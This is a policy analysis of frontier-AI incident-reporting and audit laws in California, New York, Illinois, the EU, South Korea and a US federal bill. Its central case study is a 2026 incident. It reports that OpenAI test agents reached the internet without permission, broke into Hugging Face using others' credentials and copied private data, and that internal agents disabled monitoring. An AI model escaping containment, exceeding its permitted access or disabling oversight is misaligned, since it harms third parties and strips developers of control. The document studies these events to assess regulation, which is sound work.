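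### From the first signs to the full account

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when the company was training several research models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Some agents communicated with one another and reached the internet in tests where OpenAI had permitted neither. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was, and testing soon resumed.

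From about 10 July, agents looking for answers to a cybersecurity test got into Hugging Face's servers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to the complaint's figures in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

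Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on the platform. The company later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. It first attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. The full account came out on 26 August, as did a separate report by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. According to OpenAI, the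 incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered the incident. OpenAI said in August that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and notified Hugging Face. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The date matters because deadlines under the reporting laws generally run from when the developer discovers an incident.

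### Four deadlines

The table compares the deadlines for a first report. The dates assume that OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July and that each law was in force and covered it.

| | First report due | Who receives it | Date for this incident | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | European AI Office | 25 July | Applied to signatories, including OpenAI |
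| California | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority | 4 August | In force |
| New York | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 23 July | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours in the most urgent cases | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 23 July | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most requirements starting by 2028 |

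In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley calls New York's 72-hour reporting deadline a "marked departure" from California's law. Illinois has the same deadline, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* describes when the Illinois law's requirements begin.

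OpenAI made its public announcement on 21 July, early enough to meet every deadline in the table. A shorter deadline would have made little difference. However, the announcement told the public much less than the August report did, and the public did not learn about the warning signs from late May until 26 August.

The European rules handle this problem best. A signatory's report under Commitment 9 of the Code must include the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute. The developer updates the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final version within 60 days after that. Developers provide much less on California's incident form, and they "may" amend their reports later but don't have to. New York asks for the same few details as California, according to Morrison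 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A reporting deadline doesn't help much if the company doesn't recognise an incident. OpenAI's team saw agents using the internet without permission about six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have filed a report in May only if someone had understood that this was reportable, and it probably wasn't under California's definition.

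### Why SB 53 did not apply

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
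2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A test designed to elicit this behaviour doesn't count.

The first and third kinds are ruled out because they require a death or injury, and nobody has reported one from the attack. The second requires harm on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risks, which for property means more than $1 billion. The law includes intangible property, so stolen data might count, but five datasets are very unlikely to be worth that much.

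Whether the incident fits the fourth kind is less clear. OpenAI was testing how well models could hack assigned targets, and subverting OpenAI's own controls was not part of the task, so the exception for tests may not apply. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That sounds like an increased catastrophic risk. The state's best counterargument is probably that exploiting a software flaw is not "deceptive", since it is different from lying to the people in charge. But an agent that logs in with someone else's credentials is arguably doing both.

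A later case fits the fourth kind better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The agents are not known to have harmed another company, but they interfered directly with OpenAI's oversight. If they did so through deception and materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

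California's SB 53 covers frontier models from development onwards, even if they are never released, and its incident form includes a question about internal use. The attack fell outside the incident rules because it did too little damage. OpenAI also did not have to publish a transparency report on the prototype, because it never released the model.

New York's law would probably have had the same result. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that New York's governor amended the law to bring it closer to California's. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same four kinds of incident for New York, so New York will require faster reports than California, but of the same narrow set of events. Illinois's law also uses the term "critical safety incident" and is aimed at catastrophic, large-scale harm, so the theft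 of five datasets would probably fit poorly there too.

Illinois improves on California in one respect. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, the state's Attorney General will receive incident reports directly, along with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. In California, the disaster agency receives the reports and may pass them on.

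### The European gap for unreleased models

European law has a more suitable definition of a serious incident but may not cover the model. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. An intrusion by hundreds of agents over two and a half days seems a natural candidate for reporting, and nobody would have to show $1 billion in damage.

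The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company becomes a "provider", with duties to report incidents and secure its models, when it places a model on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, points out that the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack falls into this exclusion. It concludes that there is substantial room to argue about whether the Act's duties apply to tests before release.

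The exclusion makes sense for a model that has no effect until someone buys it, and a university shouldn't have to file safety reports on every prototype. But a prototype with tools can do damage as soon as someone runs it, even if nobody in Europe can buy it yet.

The AI Office could reply that the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had offered a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. By OpenAI's account, Sol's agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Their part was smaller, but it might be enough for the Office to treat the incident as one involving a model on the market. The Office could also rely on the Code, which forbids signatories from using a model internally unless they have found its risks acceptable. This reply is weaker because the Code is a voluntary guide to the Act's duties and can't extend them to models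 the Act excludes.

Neither OpenAI nor the European Commission appears to have published the documents OpenAI first sent voluntarily or its later replies to the Commission's formal requests, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed a serious-incident report under the Code or offered the information as a courtesy. A formal report would be a useful precedent because it would suggest that at least one leading developer accepts that a test of an unreleased model can trigger the duty to report.

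Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI on the repairs and did not publicly seek damages. Huxiu's commentary calls this a rational business decision for a company with its own security team, but warns that the victims of a similar attack on a hospital or a power grid might not even be able to identify the source of the harm. A duty to report to a public authority matters most in such cases.

### Would a periodic report have shown the weakness?

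Of the reporting requirements in force, SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use come closest to an early warning. A developer filing at the end of each quarter would have submitted one around 30 June, five weeks after OpenAI's team noticed the agents on the internet and ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

Such a summary could easily have missed the problem. OpenAI says that even the leaders of its July security response did not appreciate what the team had seen in May, so there is little reason to think that the people writing a regulatory filing would have known more. They might also have decided that a cybersecurity test was not "internal use", a term SB 53 doesn't define, or that a weakness in the test's containment was not a catastrophic risk. The summary also could not have listed software flaws that nobody had discovered.

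But OpenAI could have reported one important weakness without discovering anything new. Before the incident, it monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

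To learn that some of OpenAI's most dangerous tests lacked a safeguard it used elsewhere, a regulator would have needed to ask a question such as "On which internal tests of your most capable models does monitoring not run, and what protects outsiders during those tests?" and get an honest answer. SB 53 does not require the summary to answer specific questions, so a developer could write that it monitors "many" training runs and leave out the rest.

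A report containing this information would have given officials a reason to intervene, though it would not by itself have prevented the attack. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. These rules are specific enough that a later report could record whether the company followed them.

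### The Attorney General's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance statute. Neither law is specific to AI, and neither requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Bonta can therefore bring the case even if the attack was not a critical safety incident under SB 53.

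The complaint makes two groups of allegations, one of which concerns OpenAI's conduct. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of sensitive health information. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

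The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public when it assured them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

According to Xinhua, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. "Loss of control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the break-in at Hugging Face, so the undisclosed incidents were not necessarily serious. But the state needed an investigation to get even the total. With a broader definition of a reportable incident, officials could have received individual reports as the incidents occurred.

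Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants OpenAI to repay any money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the practices, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to each customer as a violation.

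The order would probably matter much more than the money. To decide whether OpenAI's tests are a public nuisance, a judge may have to consider whether its safeguards were good enough, and an order could specify how OpenAI must improve them. SB 53 gives no official that power. But litigation is slow and expensive, and courts normally judge whether safeguards were good enough only after something has gone wrong.

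OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, which gives his first point some support, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI's earlier assurances were false. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", and the court has not yet tested them.

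The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state was joining a coalition of 15 states that wanted OpenAI to account for the breach.

### OpenAI's amendments and Wiener's bill

On 21 August, three months before the suit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting past a company's internal controls.

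The proposal would fix much of what went wrong in July. Compulsory monitoring would have covered the tests that OpenAI had left out. The proposed definition of a serious incident has no casualty or damage threshold, and it covers "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Helpfully, the word "could" seems to include near misses.

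But the definition fits the Hugging Face attack so closely that it leaves out other warning signs. Because it requires a third party, it would not cover the agents that took over OpenAI's own research systems in the same month, or the agents that disabled monitoring. A model that evades its developer's oversight inside the company may be a more worrying sign than one that steals test answers from someone else.

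Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake by vetoing the broader SB 1047 in 2024 and later signing the narrower law. The text of SB 1047 supports him. It would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example through a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. Developers would have had to report such an incident even if the harm did not occur and no deception was involved.

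OpenAI could still have argued that the attack on Hugging Face did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of a much larger harm, but its own description of a "warning shot" would have made that hard. SB 1047's definition might well also have covered the agents that disabled monitoring in October, but OpenAI's proposed amendment would not cover them.

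## New York, Illinois and South Korea: supervising offices and yearly audits

New York and Illinois copied most of their frontier AI laws from California's SB 53, including the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. California's officials can't decide what goes into those summaries or check whether they are accurate. New York has created an office that can write rules on what developers must report, and Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. South Korea's shorter law requires developers of the largest models to reduce their risks and send the results to a ministry.

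### New York's new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. That experience is more relevant than a disaster agency's, though it doesn't include testing AI models.

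The office is known as DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. In September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Gilman is a lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. It does not cover risks or safeguards. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model's ownership changes.

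DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also lists a missing statement among the violations for which the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million.

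Large developers pay a fee that covers all of the office's operating costs. They pay in "pro rata" shares, though the Act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of the New York bill had this provision. The fee could help DIGIT avoid the European AI Office's staff shortage, because it could hire virologists and security engineers without competing with schools and hospitals for money.

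### What DIGIT receives, demands and publishes

Every three months, large developers will send DIGIT a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The main weakness of this wording, which comes from California's law, is that a developer that makes no assessments may send no summary. However, New York requires developers to get the office's agreement to report on a different schedule, whereas California only requires them to give notice. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that large developers consider negotiating for less frequent summaries, so DIGIT may receive such requests early on.

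DIGIT can share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. In California, it is unclear whether the official who enforces the law may see such summaries. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

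The biggest difference from California is DIGIT's power to write rules. It may adopt regulations to implement the Act "as needed" and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The New York State Senate gives three examples: information from after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of developers' frameworks.

With this power, DIGIT could probably fix many of the problems with the summaries. It could require each one to name the models, describe the tests and safeguards, and estimate the residual risk, and require a developer with no assessments to confirm that in writing. It could also ask developers which internal tests run without monitoring. The answers might have exposed the gap at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. DIGIT doesn't appear to have proposed any such rule yet.

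The same power probably doesn't extend to the safeguards themselves. The Act authorises extra requirements for *information*, and none of its provisions sets a level of acceptable risk. A rule that filters must stop 99% of hazardous requests would therefore be open to challenge in court. According to Spangler, Hochul has said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", but DIGIT would probably need a new law to require one. The Act also doesn't expressly let the office inspect a developer's records or test its models. Each company must name someone to receive officials' questions, but the Act sets no deadline for answering them.

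The Act requires DIGIT to publish little beyond a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. From 2028 the office must write a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law that it recommends. It has to send this report only to the governor and certain legislators, but it may well publish it anyway. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, says the office will publish it.

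The Attorney General, Letitia James, handles most enforcement. On 17 November she announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and her office was still hiring for it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster points out that the RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protection that California's law provides. James's office has publicised a portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development, but workers who use it would have to rely on other employment laws for protection.

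New York may also get technical help. Hochul has announced a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). The state plans to bring together more than 80 researchers there, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the funding at $55 million. The researchers could tell DIGIT that a framework's threshold is too high or its tests too easy, but neither they nor DIGIT could make the developer change the framework. The Act also gives the centre no right to see unpublished evidence.

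### How New York lost its audit and its safety standard

The RAISE Act originally required a yearly independent audit. In a letter included in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition named the audits as a main concern and called the bill's burdens on developers "unworkable". MultiState reports that legislators removed the requirement in an amendment before Hochul's final negotiations. The bill both chambers had passed by June 2025 did require "annual reviews", according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature*. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* still listed third-party audits at that point, probably because it relied on an older text.

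Hochul's later rewrite removed a ban on unreasonable risk, which mattered more for adequacy. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have given the state a legal basis to argue that a developer's safeguards were too weak, even if the developer had followed its own framework. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In March 2026 she signed the amendment, which replaced the whole text with one close to California's. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

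Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also mentions pressure from the technology industry. The complaint about specificity is partly fair, because developers couldn't have known in advance what a court would call unreasonable. But courts apply standards of reasonableness to drugs, cars and buildings. Legislators also gave DIGIT the power to write rules, so they could have let it define the term instead of removing the duty that most needed rules.

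### The Illinois audit

Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a requirement that New York dropped. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the state's House approved the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to none in May 2026, after a 52–5 vote in the Senate. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

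The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is much less clear whether they exclude one that earns most of its income from testing the developer's models. The developer also chooses its auditor without the state's approval and can switch auditors the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

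An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Accounting firms may lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but AI auditors will largely have to develop theirs.

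Auditors must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require them to read these materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a hundred pages of test results with the developer's framework. The Act also refers only to "materials", which a developer could argue doesn't include the model itself.

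The table sets out what the auditor must report, with invented findings about a developer's biological safeguards.

| Required content | A possible finding |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer has substantially complied | The developer ran every biology test in its framework |
| Material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations | It tested its filters every six weeks instead of monthly because two testers had left, and should hire replacements |
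| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority | The head of safety can delay a launch, but nobody sends her the results of failed filter tests |
| The audit's method and the information reviewed | The auditors read six months of test logs at the company's office |
| The audit staff, any conflicts of interest, how the firm manages them, and the lead auditor's signature | One auditor worked for the developer until 2025 |

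Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. If officials ask for the report itself, the developer can still redact it on the same grounds as in California. So officials may learn no more from the report than the public does. But Illinois legislators exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so they seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in an investigation.

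A developer that fails to commission an audit or breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalties as in New York. Only the Attorney General can sue. The Act doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, but a published finding that it broke its framework would help the Attorney General build a case.

### Compliance or adequacy?

The Illinois audit covers a large developer's "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework. As in California, the framework must describe how the company reviews whether its mitigations are adequate. An auditor can therefore check whether that review took place as described, but doesn't have to decide whether its conclusion was correct.

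The hypothetical developer described earlier, which rejected biological filters to avoid annoying paying customers, would pass this audit. When assessing internal controls, the auditor might usefully note that the chair of the committee that made the decision was also responsible for sales, but the model would stay on sale without filters.

The audit will still check more than the developer's paperwork, because the same section of the Act includes California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its filters stop 99% of hazardous requests while its internal logs show 90%, an auditor who sees the logs should report the discrepancy, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The auditor cannot, however, fault the developer for stopping too few requests.

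The section also includes the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. An auditor could compare each summary with the full assessment behind it. In California, probably only an employee could do that. This comparison may be the most valuable part of the audit for regulators, although legal commentators have said little about it. Reports of critical safety incidents come under another section, so the audit covers them only as far as the developer's framework does.

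Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is accurate if "verification" means checking a company's claims and conduct. The audit could give companies another reason to keep their commitments few and vague. Illinois legislators could have reduced this risk by asking the auditor to say where a framework was too vague to test.

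### Objections to audits and the supporters' replies

Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* reports that the audits remain contentious among some industry groups. The clearest objections come from the coalition that opposed the New York bill. In its letter, the coalition treats audits as part of a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" that would slow innovation, and warns that developers might need approval before releasing a model.

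That criticism doesn't fit the Illinois law well, because the audit is yearly and a developer can release models before, during and after it. The cost is also unlikely to be a serious burden for companies with revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for most of the Illinois requirements, and to have until 2028 to prepare for the audit.

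Supporters answer that companies shouldn't assess themselves. Scott Wisor, policy director at the Secure AI Project, complains that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*. MIRI used almost the same words to the four senators in 2024. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Wisor's argument is a good reason to audit companies' compliance with their frameworks, but such an audit can prevent the catastrophe Edly-Allen describes only if following the framework would prevent it.

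A better objection than cost is that the audits will come too late. Frontier developers replace their best models so quickly that a yearly audit will partly cover models that are no longer the most dangerous. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, only for hiring the auditor. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so an auditor who began work in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine, and useful reports may not appear until late that year.

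Audits tied to releases would be more timely, but developers are reluctant to let outsiders decide whether a model can be released. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically block any model that hadn't passed independent safety tests, according to 張.

### South Korea's results to a ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, a company whose AI system exceeds a threshold of training computation must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the three American states.

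A Korean report must therefore cover mitigation, whereas an American quarterly summary can leave it out. But Article 32 has no list of contents like the one for the European Model Report, and it sets no fixed interval for reporting. It leaves the details of submission to the minister, who sets them by notice and can change them without going back to parliament. Large foreign developers must appoint a representative in South Korea, whose duties include submitting the results.

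The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. Because the Act requires companies to mitigate risks, officials could argue that a very weak safeguard breaks the law, which New York's and Illinois's officials can't easily do. The Act doesn't define adequate mitigation, though, so a company could dispute such an order. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so it won't collect any before 2027.

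## American federal plans of 2026: licensed verifiers, government examiners and a voluntary accord

The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 can check whether a developer kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate. Three federal plans from 2026 differ on who should judge their adequacy. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would assign this to government-licensed private firms, while the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would assign it to government examiners. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, the only one of the three plans in effect, companies oversee themselves and hire their own auditors.

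### Three tiers of developer

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Like the 2024 Senate bill, it puts the Commerce Department in charge, through a new Under Secretary for AI Security. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. The act covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on larger companies.

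| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A public transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published framework that meets federal minimum requirements; a yearly compliance audit; a confidential summary of risk from internal use every three months |
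| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

The spending test partly closes a gap in California's law, which assigns its heavier duties by revenue alone. A start-up that had earned $60 million in three years and spent $2 billion on AI would count as large under the bill, but one with no revenue would still fall outside the two upper tiers. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. MIRI wanted the opposite in 2024, when it warned that dangerous capabilities would need less and less computing power.

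The bill also fixes some of the wording that weakens California's reports. It calls for a summary of "an assessment" of risk from internal use, rather than California's "any assessment", which suggests that developers must do one. The Under Secretary would have to review each summary and approve any schedule other than quarterly.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also much wider. "Loss of control" of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would very probably have qualified. The incident in which agents disabled OpenAI's monitoring probably would have too. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company with 80 minor escapes could dispute whether most of them count.

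The yearly audit of large developers would closely follow the Illinois law, but the auditor would also get access to staff and computer systems. The auditor would check only whether the developer complied with its own framework.

### How a licensed verifier would work

An IVO is a private body that the government licenses to assess developers' safeguards. To get a licence, it would send the Under Secretary a plan that sets out its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

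Each very large developer would hire an IVO and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models that the developer uses only internally. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer therefore couldn't pass just by following its own rules if those rules were lax.

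The IVO would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If a report arrived on 1 March, the process would run as follows:

1. By 15 March, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
2. Within seven days of that reply, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
3. By 31 March, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

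If an IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. Officials could therefore learn of a sharp fall in a model's refusals, such as the one SecureBio measured in Grok 4.7, well before the next scheduled report, if the IVO noticed it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

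The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it. Few companies exceed both of the upper thresholds, so an IVO might depend on two or three clients for most of its income, which would be hard to reconcile with independence from the AI industry. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, but it doesn't limit how much an IVO can earn from one client.

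An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It would keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable flaw, which could make the serious ones harder to find.

The bill would make an IVO immune from suits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But this immunity covers gross carelessness as well as honest mistakes, and the threat of losing a licence is a weak substitute for liability once an IVO has missed a danger that led to catastrophe.

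The system would also start slowly. A very large developer would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients, and would have no duty to hire one if nobody qualified for a licence. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the first licence came a year later, the duty would begin in January 2029.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

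Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test applies regardless of the thresholds a developer has set for itself. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have no such general test of how much risk is too much.

The obvious way to apply it is to compare expected values. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits over a year. With its current filters, the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million, or $10 billion. The expected benefits are larger, so the mitigation is acceptable.

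If the chance is 1 in 400 instead, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate the probability of such an attack precisely enough to tell these two cases apart. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a developer would have a strong incentive to hire the more optimistic one.

The wording leaves other choices open, and each could decide the result.

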